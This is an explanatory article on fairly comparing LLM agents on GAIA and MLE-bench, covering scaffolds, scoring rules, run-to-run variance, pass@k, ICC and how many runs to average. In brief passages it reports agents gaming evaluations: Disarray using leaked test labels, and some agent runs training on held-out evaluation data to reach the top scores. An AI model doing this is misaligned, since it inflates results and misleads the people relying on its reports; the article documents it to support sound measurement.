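# Running LLM agent benchmarks fairly: repeated runs, tool budgets, time limits and single-run results on GAIA and MLE-bench

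## What GAIA and MLE-bench measure, and what has to be held equal

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. To measure how good an agent is, researchers give it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and count the ones it completes. GAIA and MLE-bench are two widely used benchmarks. GAIA consists of short factual questions that require steps such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet or doing arithmetic. MLE-bench consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset, and an agent usually has 24 hours for each one. Both benchmarks score an agent as a percentage, which depends on the agent but also on how many times researchers ran it, which tools it had, how much it could spend, what machine it used and how long it was allowed to run.

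Papers use several terms loosely, so this section defines them first. The *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools and control logic around the model, and an agent is a model plus its scaffold. The *harness* is separate software that assigns the tasks, starts the agent, enforces the limits and scores the result. A *run* is one complete pass of an agent over the benchmark's tasks, or over a single task where the context makes that clear. *Praxist* (2026) calls this a "sweep". Elsewhere in computing, a *seed* is the number that starts a random generator, and fixing it makes a calculation repeatable. In agent papers, it usually labels one independent repeat of a run, so knowing that a result came from "seed 2" does not help anyone reproduce it.

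The line between harness and agent is easiest to see when someone moves a benchmark from one harness to another. For the GAIA port in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the developers first tested the harness without an agent by submitting the correct answers to all 165 public questions and confirming that all of them passed. They then ran one fixed agent, the OpenHands scaffold with GPT-5-mini, on both the old and new harnesses to check whether the results matched. Even this check required a decision about limits, and they extended the standard timeout by half, to 45 iterations.

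### A GAIA question from start to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One of the easier ones asks for the enrollment count of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The harness gives the agent the question and a prompt that specifies the answer format. Some questions also come with an image, a spreadsheet or a sound file. A capable agent searches for the trial, opens its registry entry, finds the enrollment figure and ends with "FINAL ANSWER: 90". The harness marks this correct because 90 matches the stored answer. There is no partial credit, and how the agent found the answer does not affect the score.

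Mialon and colleagues call the comparison a "quasi exact match". The scoring function normalizes the answer according to its type (number, string or list), then requires it to match the reference answer. This is quick and cheap, but format can still matter. One of the hardest sample questions asks for an astronaut's surname and a number of minutes, with commas as thousands separators. The answer printed in the paper is "White; 5876", without the comma, so an agent that follows the instruction gets the point only if the scoring function removes its comma. Some groups loosen the rule. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for example, combines answer matching with a semantic check, which could accept answers that a strict matcher rejects.

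GAIA's questions come in three levels, based on how many steps and tools the human annotators needed. Level 1 questions take at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions take several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either. In 2023, people got 92% of the questions right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.

GAIA's validation set has 165 questions with public answers (53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3). The test set has the other 301, which *XferAgent* (2026) breaks down as 93, 159 and 49 by level, and the benchmark's maintainers keep those answers hidden. The original paper counted 166 validation and 300 test questions. Many research papers report validation scores because anyone can score that set, but a model may have seen the answers in training, or an agent may find them online. In *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026),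 some of the methods in a results table ran on only the 103 text-only validation questions. A "GAIA score" can therefore refer to any of three question sets, and a single question is worth 0.33 points on the test set, 0.61 on the validation set and 0.97 on the text-only subset.

GAIA's official leaderboard requires little of entrants. They submit a file with a task identifier and an answer for each question, and can include a trace of the agent's reasoning. The maintainers advise entrants to use the prompt from the paper, and ask them not to repost the validation set or train on it. Would-be entrants also post requests for permission to submit on the leaderboard's discussion page at Hugging Face, the company that hosts it. The instructions don't list permitted tools or set a spending cap, a time limit, a standard machine or a minimum number of runs. The older table of validation entries,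 GAIA's *results public*, has columns for the model family, the system prompt and the date, but none for repeats or cost. For their own entries, the maintainers averaged over runs in the paper where they could, but they post only the best run on the leaderboard.

Mialon and colleagues deliberately left the choice of tools open because they wanted to test agents on the real web and worried that a benchmark with prescribed interfaces would measure familiarity with those interfaces. They also expected plain questions without worked examples to limit the influence of the test setup. The scaffold comparisons below show that this expectation has not held up well for modern agents.

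### An MLE-bench competition from start to score

MLE-bench is much more elaborate than GAIA. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, selected 75 Kaggle competitions and packaged each with a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps test data private even after a competition ends. In those cases, the team made a new test set from the public training data, normally using a tenth of it, so the comparison with human entrants is close but not exact.

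In the Statoil iceberg challenge, the agent must tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. It starts in an isolated container with the data and some Python packages. It writes code, trains models, tests them on data it has set aside, and tries again. It can check whether its submission file is valid as often as it likes through a local server, which doesn't return a score. Chan and colleagues also forbid it to write predictions by hand or look up other people's solutions. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, traces one such run over 24 hours. The agent's best validation loss fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597, partly because it abandoned an unproductive line of neural networks, restored an earlier saved state and trained tree-based models on features it had already computed.

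At the end the grader scores the agent's file of predictions. The metric for this competition is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and where lower is better. Answering "50%" for every image gives 0.693. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the gold threshold is 0.11374, the score of the 16th team out of 3,330. The grader places the agent on that leaderboard as if it had competed at the time, and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

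| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams | top 10, plus 0.2% of teams |

In this competition of 3,330 teams, bronze goes down to rank 333 and silver to about rank 166. ScienceFlow won a medal in each of three runs. MLE-bench's main score, the medal rate, is the percentage of attempts that earn at least bronze.

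Medals depend on score thresholds, so a small difference in score can decide whether an attempt earns one. On a task about spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams share the perfect score, so anything less misses gold. Thresholds can also change how agents rank. In *MLE-World* (2026), the basic AIDE scaffold won gold in 11.8% of attempts over 17 tasks, while a policy called Fusion won gold in 5.9%. Yet Fusion produced a valid submission more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its average percentile on the human leaderboards was 10.4 points higher. Which one is better depends on whether occasional excellent results matter more than consistently decent ones. *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on the percentile and gives medal rates only for comparison with other papers.

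Chan and colleagues sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time the models take to train. The 22 low-complexity competitions would take under two hours, the 38 medium ones two to ten hours, and the 15 high ones more than ten. The low-complexity group is also released as MLE-bench Lite, for people who lack the resources to run the full benchmark. Lite has 158 GB of data, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. Its scores are coarser, since one competition changes a single run's score by 4.55 points on Lite and 1.33 points on the full benchmark.

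Unlike GAIA, MLE-bench comes with a recommended setup. Its maintainers ask for at least three seeds, with the result reported as the mean plus or minus one standard error of the mean (SEM), which is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. The default time limit is 24 hours per competition, and the default machine has 36 virtual CPU cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. Entrants may depart from these defaults, and many do, but they should report it. Chan and colleagues also want developers to state the model, the scaffold, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts contained any solutions to Kaggle competitions.

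### The best scores so far

The top GAIA test score on 15 July 2026 was 93.36%, which the company CustomGPT.ai had submitted on 3 June. The company reports this as 281 of 301 questions in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). (Its "agent harness" is a scaffold by the definitions above.) The next two systems answered 280 correctly and the fifth answered 277. Walker, in *GAIA (General AI Assistants)*, notes that the maintainers updated the results on 7 October and that the live board has newer entries, so the top score may have risen by a question or two, out of the 20 that CustomGPT.ai's system missed.

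The MLE-bench record is more recent and less clear. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reports a medal rate of 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, from one run each. It lists another system, AIBuildAI-2, also at 70.7%. ScienceFlow had reached 70.22 ± 1.18% in August, over three runs. The agent Disarray scored higher than any of them in February, at 77.78%, but its developers acknowledge that it uses leaked test labels, and Chen and colleagues leave out entries that used feedback from the test set.

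Pro² Agent's 24-hour run won 53 medals, and ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51. These counts are too close to show which agent is better at 24 hours, even if their percentages differ in the second decimal. The 57 medals at 48 hours are a clearer improvement, but they took twice the time.

### Equal for which question?

All the scores in the last few paragraphs belong to whole systems. The top GAIA entry uses Claude for reasoning, Gemini for vision and OpenAI models where they help. Steel.dev, which tracks agent leaderboards, lists six model families behind an entry from Alibaba Cloud that led in April 2026. These rankings suit readers who want to know which complete product answers the most questions. For this purpose, developers can choose any model and scaffold, since those choices are part of what is being tested. But the questions, the scoring rule, the number of attempts that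 count and the rules on outside help must be the same for every entry. Time, hardware and money should also be the same, or at least stated, because otherwise the better-funded entry may win because of its funding. The table from Chen and colleagues mixes different models, machines and running times, and they call it context "rather than a controlled comparison".

A fair comparison gives each agent the same number of attempts, because a weaker system can look stronger if it is scored on several attempts and the other on one. The usual standard is pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt. Chan and colleagues found that the medal rate of OpenAI's o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold rose from 16.9% on one attempt to 34.1% when the best of eight counted.

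To compare models, a researcher has to keep the scaffold, prompts, tools, limits and harness fixed. *From Inertia to Objectivity* reports such a comparison on the GAIA validation set. One scaffold scored 61.82% with GPT-4o, 67.88% with GPT-4.1, 72.73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81.21% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Changing only the model produced a spread of 19 points, or 32 questions.

A model ranking under one scaffold may not hold under another. In January 2026, the *GAIA Benchmark* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) listed o4-mini at 58.18% with low reasoning effort and 54.55% with high effort under the HAL Generalist Agent, a general-purpose scaffold. Outside that scaffold the order was reversed, with 47.88% for low effort and 55.76% for high. Each figure comes from one run, so some of the reversal could be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high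 effort scored 64.24% under the HAL scaffold and 35.76% in its other entry, at a similar cost. Anyone who compares models on GAIA should probably try at least two scaffolds before calling one model better in general.

Comparing *scaffolds* requires keeping the model the same, down to its exact version and reasoning setting, along with the tools, budget and installed software. Chan and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on MLE-bench. AIDE, which its developers built for Kaggle competitions, got a medal rate of 8.7%, while the general-purpose scaffolds OpenHands and MLAB got 4.4% and 0.8%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that the AiScientist scaffold reached 81.82% on MLE-bench Lite with each of two models. Its lead over the best matched rival was 16.67 points with GLM-5 but only 4.55 points with Gemini-3-Flash. On 22 competitions, 4.55 points is one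 extra medal per run. The benefit of a scaffold depends on the model, so a gain measured with one model is weak evidence that another model would gain as much.

Papers often put matched and unmatched results in the same table. Chen and colleagues compared Pro² Agent on MLE-bench Lite with two variants of their own, using the same models, tools, software and training budgets. The first complete solution from Pro² Agent won a medal in 57.6% of attempts, against 28.8% for a variant that looked up relevant methods first and 12.1% for one that simply started coding. The differences between these three results therefore reflect the scaffold. The same table lists a rival system, MARS, also at 28.8%. Chen and colleagues computed that figure from the MARS developers' published runs, which used a different model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the gap between Pro² Agent and MARS reflects differences between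 whole systems.

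## Why the same agent scores differently when run again

An agent run twice in one afternoon on GAIA's 165 public questions will usually get scores that differ by a few questions, even with the same model, scaffold and settings. A three-point lead over another agent therefore means little if the same agent's score can change by three points between runs. This variation comes from how the model selects words, the arithmetic on the server, the tools, and timing.

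### Sources of variation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the *temperature* setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always leads to the same text.

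Setting a model's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its output repeatable, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size and the way the hardware schedules parallel work among the reasons that runs differ at temperature 0. The reasoning models in that study had no temperature setting at all. Users of a hosted model also can't control which build of it the provider is running that day.

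Tools add variation from outside the model. A search engine may return different results an hour later, a page may fail to load, or a service may reject a request because it has received too many. This affects GAIA more than MLE-bench, where agents work mostly with local files.

When runs have a time limit, scores can depend on how quickly servers respond. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues stopped any GAIA attempt that reached 120 seconds and marked it wrong, so a slow server could make an agent fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. On MLE-bench, slow replies from the model leave less of the 24 hours for training, and a machine that runs short of memory can also make scores vary. Grading can vary too if another language model does it, as in the study by Mustahsan and colleagues, whereas GAIA's own answer matcher always grades the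 same answer the same way.

### How one word changed a bug fix

Small differences can grow because an agent reads its own earlier output at every step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from GitHub software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. In one task, the agent has to add a method to Paginator, the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that programmers can loop over the pages directly.

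Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B on this task twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, the first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It found the right file but inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and it failed the task. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

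Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the different wording. That is plausible, but two runs can't prove it, since the first run's mistake could have had some other, later cause. Restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 would show how much that word mattered.

### How far scores moved in 60,000 attempts

To measure the effect on whole benchmark scores, Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They tested each combination at its usual temperature and at temperature 0, for a total of 12 setups. They ran each setup ten times on 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls.

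The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
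| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0 varied the most, solving 60.6% of the tasks in one run and 66.6% in another, a difference of 30 tasks.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores more repeatable. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six rows and the same in the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these results don't show that temperature 0 increases variance. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature 0, by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

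Temperature 0 did delay when runs diverged. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1, and token 56 at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, so nearly all of the agent's work came after that. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, though they didn't test it. Both of their scaffolds keep the full conversation history, so agents that summarize or delete old material may behave differently.

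The size of the variation depends on how many tasks could go either way. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to it, and a task that it solves half the time adds the most. If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of one run's score over *N* tasks is:

SD = √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *N*

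A smaller benchmark gives noisier scores if the mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks stays the same. The median standard deviation across the 12 setups was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. With the same mix, it would be 2.6 points on GAIA's 165 validation questions and 3.9 points on MLE-bench's 75 competitions.

### pass@k and pass^k

An agent that scores 34% might solve the same third of the tasks on every run, or it might have a 34% chance of solving each task. Two measures help to tell these cases apart. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* attempts do. When *k* is 1, both equal pass@1.

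Researchers estimate them from a larger set of runs. If the agent solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. If an agent solved a task in five of ten runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten. Exactly one choice contains no successes and exactly one contains only successes, so pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%.

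Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If the agent had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. It was far more consistent than that, but it still solved 37% of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so 27% of tasks had mixed results. Retries helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than pass@1.

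pass@5 is the relevant figure for a user who can check the results and keep a good one, such as a programmer with a reliable set of tests. Someone who has no way to check should care more about pass^5.

### Run-to-run variance on GAIA

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, ran two versions of a web-search agent eight times each on GAIA's 103 text-only validation questions. Both versions used the small model Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7. The first, trained on example runs, averaged 41.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points and a range of 36.9% to 47.6%. The second, trained further with reinforcement learning, averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. On Level 3, the standard deviations were 9.4 and 9.9 points. This subset has only 12 Level 3 questions, so each is worth 8.3 points. The second version got none of them right in its worst run and four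 in its best.

Zhu and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning made the agent more stable. Across eight runs of each version, the overall standard deviations were 3.5 and 1.9 points, but luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The two versions also varied by similar amounts within each level. If the levels are independent, those amounts imply much closer overall standard deviations of about 3.0 and 2.6 points.

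Mustahsan and colleagues ran many more repeats. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions, and reported the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), a measure that medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. It splits the variation in the results into two parts. The between-question variance is how much the agent's success rate differs from one question to another, and the within-question variance is how much its results on the same question differ from run to run. Then:

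ICC = between-question variance / (between-question variance + within-question variance)

An agent that always answers the same half of the questions correctly and an agent with a 50% chance on every question both score 50% on average, but the first has an ICC of 1 and the second has an ICC of 0. Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC of 0.75 or above good and one below 0.5 poor. The last column below is calculated from their variances with the SD formula given earlier.

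| Model | GAIA level | Accuracy | ICC | SD of one run's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.0 points |

For all 165 questions together, the standard deviation comes to about 2.0 points for both models.

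The Level 3 rows show why ICC is easy to misread. GPT-4o has a much lower ICC than GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe its single-run results there as essentially unreliable, but its Level 3 score varies less from run to run than GPT-5's. GPT-4o fails most of these questions nearly every time, so its success rate differs little between questions, and the small amount of run-to-run noise makes up 70% of a small total variance. Mustahsan and colleagues warn that a low ICC can mean either an inconsistent agent or questions that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of the score is more useful for judging whether a lead in accuracy is real.

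ICC estimates also tend to be too high when there are few runs, because some of the noise then looks like a difference between questions. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64.

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team behind HAL's reliability results, ran 15 models five times each on the same 165 questions, using a single scaffold and temperature 0 where they could set it. For each question they calculated *outcome consistency*, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of correct runs. It is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if three do. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists averages of 0.58 to 0.84 for the 15 agents. After a correction for the small number of runs, these averages correspond to a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.8 points in a single run's score, in line with the 2.0 points from Mustahsan and colleagues.

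An agent can be consistent without being accurate. One agent with an accuracy of 12.9% has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as an agent with an accuracy of 79.2%. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% but an outcome consistency of only 0.60. On the *Key Findings* page, the Princeton team reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. For outcomes, part of the reason may be that a weak model that fails a question every time counts as perfectly consistent on it.

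Agents also tended to act in a different order in each run, while using similar kinds of action. Judging by the resource-consistency scores, the time, money and other resources they used on a single question typically varied by 26% to 62% of the average.

These figures help interpret single-run results, such as o4-mini scoring 3.6 points higher at low reasoning effort than at high effort on HAL's main leaderboard. If the standard deviation is between 1.7 and 2.8 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 3.6 points between 15% and 37% of the time. All these calculations assume that the agent succeeds or fails on each question independently. An outage at the search provider would affect many questions at once, so the true variance may be higher.

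### One machine-learning task, 52 times

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which hides how much the results vary on each one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) study a single task in depth. The agent gets a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has up to 40 experiments to improve it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka score the final program on a million flights that the agent never saw. They use AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scores 0.7148.

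One study paired three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the average AUC ranged from 0.7361 for the worst pairing to 0.7456 for the best, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was larger, at 0.0107. In comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker scaffold scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

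Nearly all of this variation came from differences between the programs the agent wrote. Measurement added very little, since retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002 and the sampling error from the test flights was about 0.0005.

Unusually good results may come from runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs did so, five of them by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding them lowers the best AUC from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

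Repeated runs could still detect a real difference between models. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also ran the three scaffolds 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model than GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, or about seven standard errors. With only one run of each model, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

The size of both spreads depends on the data. The test flights came from 2006, the same year as the flights the agents had used for evaluation. On flights from 2007, the standard deviation within a pairing fell to 0.0060, but the spread between the pairings' averages fell further, to 0.0021.

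### What is known about MLE-bench

This study resembles MLE-bench, but it used one small task with short experiments, so it is a limited guide to MLE-bench's 75 competitions of up to 24 hours each. Variation between runs doesn't stop an agent well inside the medal range from winning a medal, but an agent near the bronze threshold may win one on one run and miss it on the next.

Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate rose by 17 percentage points when the best of eight attempts counted. So in at least 17% of the competitions, the agent won a medal on some attempts and missed it on others.

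There is less evidence on how much the overall medal rate varies between runs. ScienceFlow's three medal counts (54, 53 and 51) give a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. About nine competitions with even odds of a medal would produce that much variation. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 13. The three runs therefore provide no useful upper limit, because if competitions are independent, the true value can't exceed 5.8 points even when every competition has even odds of a medal.

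MLE-bench Lite, with only 22 competitions, should be noisier than the full benchmark. If a third of the competitions were coin tosses and the rest always gave the same result, the score's standard deviation would be 3.3 points on the full benchmark and 6.2 points on Lite. Measuring the full benchmark's noise as carefully as Bjarnason and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified would take ten runs of one agent, or up to 18,000 hours of machine time.

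## How many runs to average

A benchmark score is uncertain because the agent might have done better or worse on the same tasks in another run, and because the people who built the benchmark might have chosen easier or harder tasks. Averaging more runs reduces only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, and more tasks are needed to reduce the uncertainty from task choice.

Both parts have simple formulas. The first is the square of the SD formula from the previous section, with the same symbols and the same assumption that tasks are independent, divided by *k*, the number of runs averaged:

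variance from run noise = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*N*²*k*)

variance from task sampling = Var(*pᵢ*) / *N*

Var(*pᵢ*) is the variance of the success probability across tasks. The square root of each result is a standard deviation, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two variances.

On a benchmark with 165 questions, the size of GAIA's validation set, an agent might always get 60 right, always get another 60 wrong, and have even odds on each of the remaining 45. Its true score would then be 50%.

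| Runs averaged | Run noise | Task sampling | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points | 3.4 points |

The relevant column depends on the claim. If the claim is that one agent answers more of these 165 questions than another, only run noise counts, because the list of questions is fixed. If the claim is that the agent is better at this kind of question in general, the choice of questions counts too. Even the combined figure is optimistic for GAIA and MLE-bench, because the formula assumes that the tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool, but researchers picked them by hand.

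Many papers estimate the standard error with the binomial formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the overall score and *n* is the number of attempts. For a single run in this example, it gives 3.9 points, the same as run noise and task sampling combined. The formula is wrong for repeated runs because it treats several attempts at one task as attempts at different tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example from small coding agents. The baseline agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. For an average of four runs, the binomial formula gives 1.75 points, which overstates the actual run noise of 1.01 points and understates the total of about 3.0 points once task sampling is included.

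### What a three-run SEM says

For MLE-bench's three-seed entries, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.30 standard errors (SEM) either side of the mean. This multiplier comes from Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. The usual multiplier of about two works for many runs but makes the interval too narrow for three, because three numbers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For the same reason, one SEM either side covers the true mean only 58% of the time, compared with 68% for a large sample.

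The leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain lists the agent MLEvolve at 61.33 ± 1.33% and ML-Master 2.0 at 56.44 ± 2.47%, where the ± values are standard errors over three runs. The 95% interval for MLEvolve is 55.6% to 67.1%. The gap between the agents is 4.9 points, with a standard error of √(1.33² + 2.47²) = 2.8 points, so it is 1.7 standard errors wide. With so few runs, it would have to be about 3.1 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the true gap is about −4 to +14 points. MLEvolve is probably the better system on these competitions, but three runs each are too few to establish that.

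An SEM of 0.00 can occur by chance even when an agent's score varies between runs. On the MLE-bench leaderboard, ten of the 26 entries have an SEM of 0.00 for the high-complexity group, which contains only 15 competitions. This means the agent won the same number of medals in all three runs, possibly in different competitions. If an agent had a 50% chance of a medal in each of two competitions and fixed results in the rest, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but all three runs would produce the same medal count about one time in six.

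The number after the ± can also be a different statistic. *ScienceFlow* reports the same MLE-bench Lite result as 80.30 ± 1.52% with the standard error of the mean (SEM) and as 80.30 ± 2.62% with the standard deviation. Both are correct and labeled in the text, but someone who copies the figures into a new table could easily lose the label. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and scheduling problems, is more cautious. It uses three repeats and presents the standard deviation as a description of those runs, not as a confidence interval.

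A case that is harder to spot is in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 30-competition subset of MLE-bench with three seeds per competition. At 24 hours, its table lists medal rates of 72.2 ± 4.7% for the best AIRA2 agent and 78.9 ± 1.1% for its rival CobraAgent. The 4.7 matches the binomial formula for 90 separate attempts, while the 1.1 matches the SEM of three run totals. CobraAgent's score therefore appears four times as precise, although the two agents were tested about equally. Under the binomial formula, its figure would be 4.3.

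There is a better way to use three runs, because the results on individual tasks contain much more information than the three totals. Let *m* be the number of tasks on which the three runs disagree. If tasks are independent, then:

SEM of a three-run mean ≈ √*m* / (3*N*)

If an agent has mixed results on 24 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, the SEM is √24/225, or 2.2 points. This estimate pools information from every competition, so a multiplier close to 2 is reasonable. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, uses the general version for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. It calculates each task's variance across runs, divides it by that task's number of runs, sums the results, takes the square root and divides by *N*.

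The weak point of a task-by-task SEM is its assumption that tasks are independent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The agent scored the same in all five runs on 48 tasks and failed each of the other two once. If those failures were independent, the expected standard deviation of the total would be 1.1 points, but the reported figure is 1.79, which is exactly what results when both failures happen in the same run. Two failures are far too few to prove a common cause, but an outage would produce this pattern, and a task-by-task SEM would miss it. It makes sense to calculate the SEM both task by task and from the run totals, and to look for a cause if the two differ a lot.

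### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Before starting, researchers can use a power analysis to calculate how many runs they need. The calculation requires the smallest gap worth detecting (Δ), the standard deviation of a single run's score (σ), the significance level (α) and the power (1 − β). The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, usually set at 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real gap of size Δ, usually set at 80%.

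Suppose that two agents have the same σ and each gets *n* runs. The variance of each mean is σ²/*n*, so the variance of the gap is 2σ²/*n* and its standard error is σ√(2/*n*). A 5% test reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is Δ, the observed gap will vary around Δ, and it will exceed the cutoff 80% of the time only if Δ is a further 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore:

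Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the general formula:

*n* ≥ 2 × (*z*₁₋α/₂ + *z*₁₋β)² × σ² / Δ²

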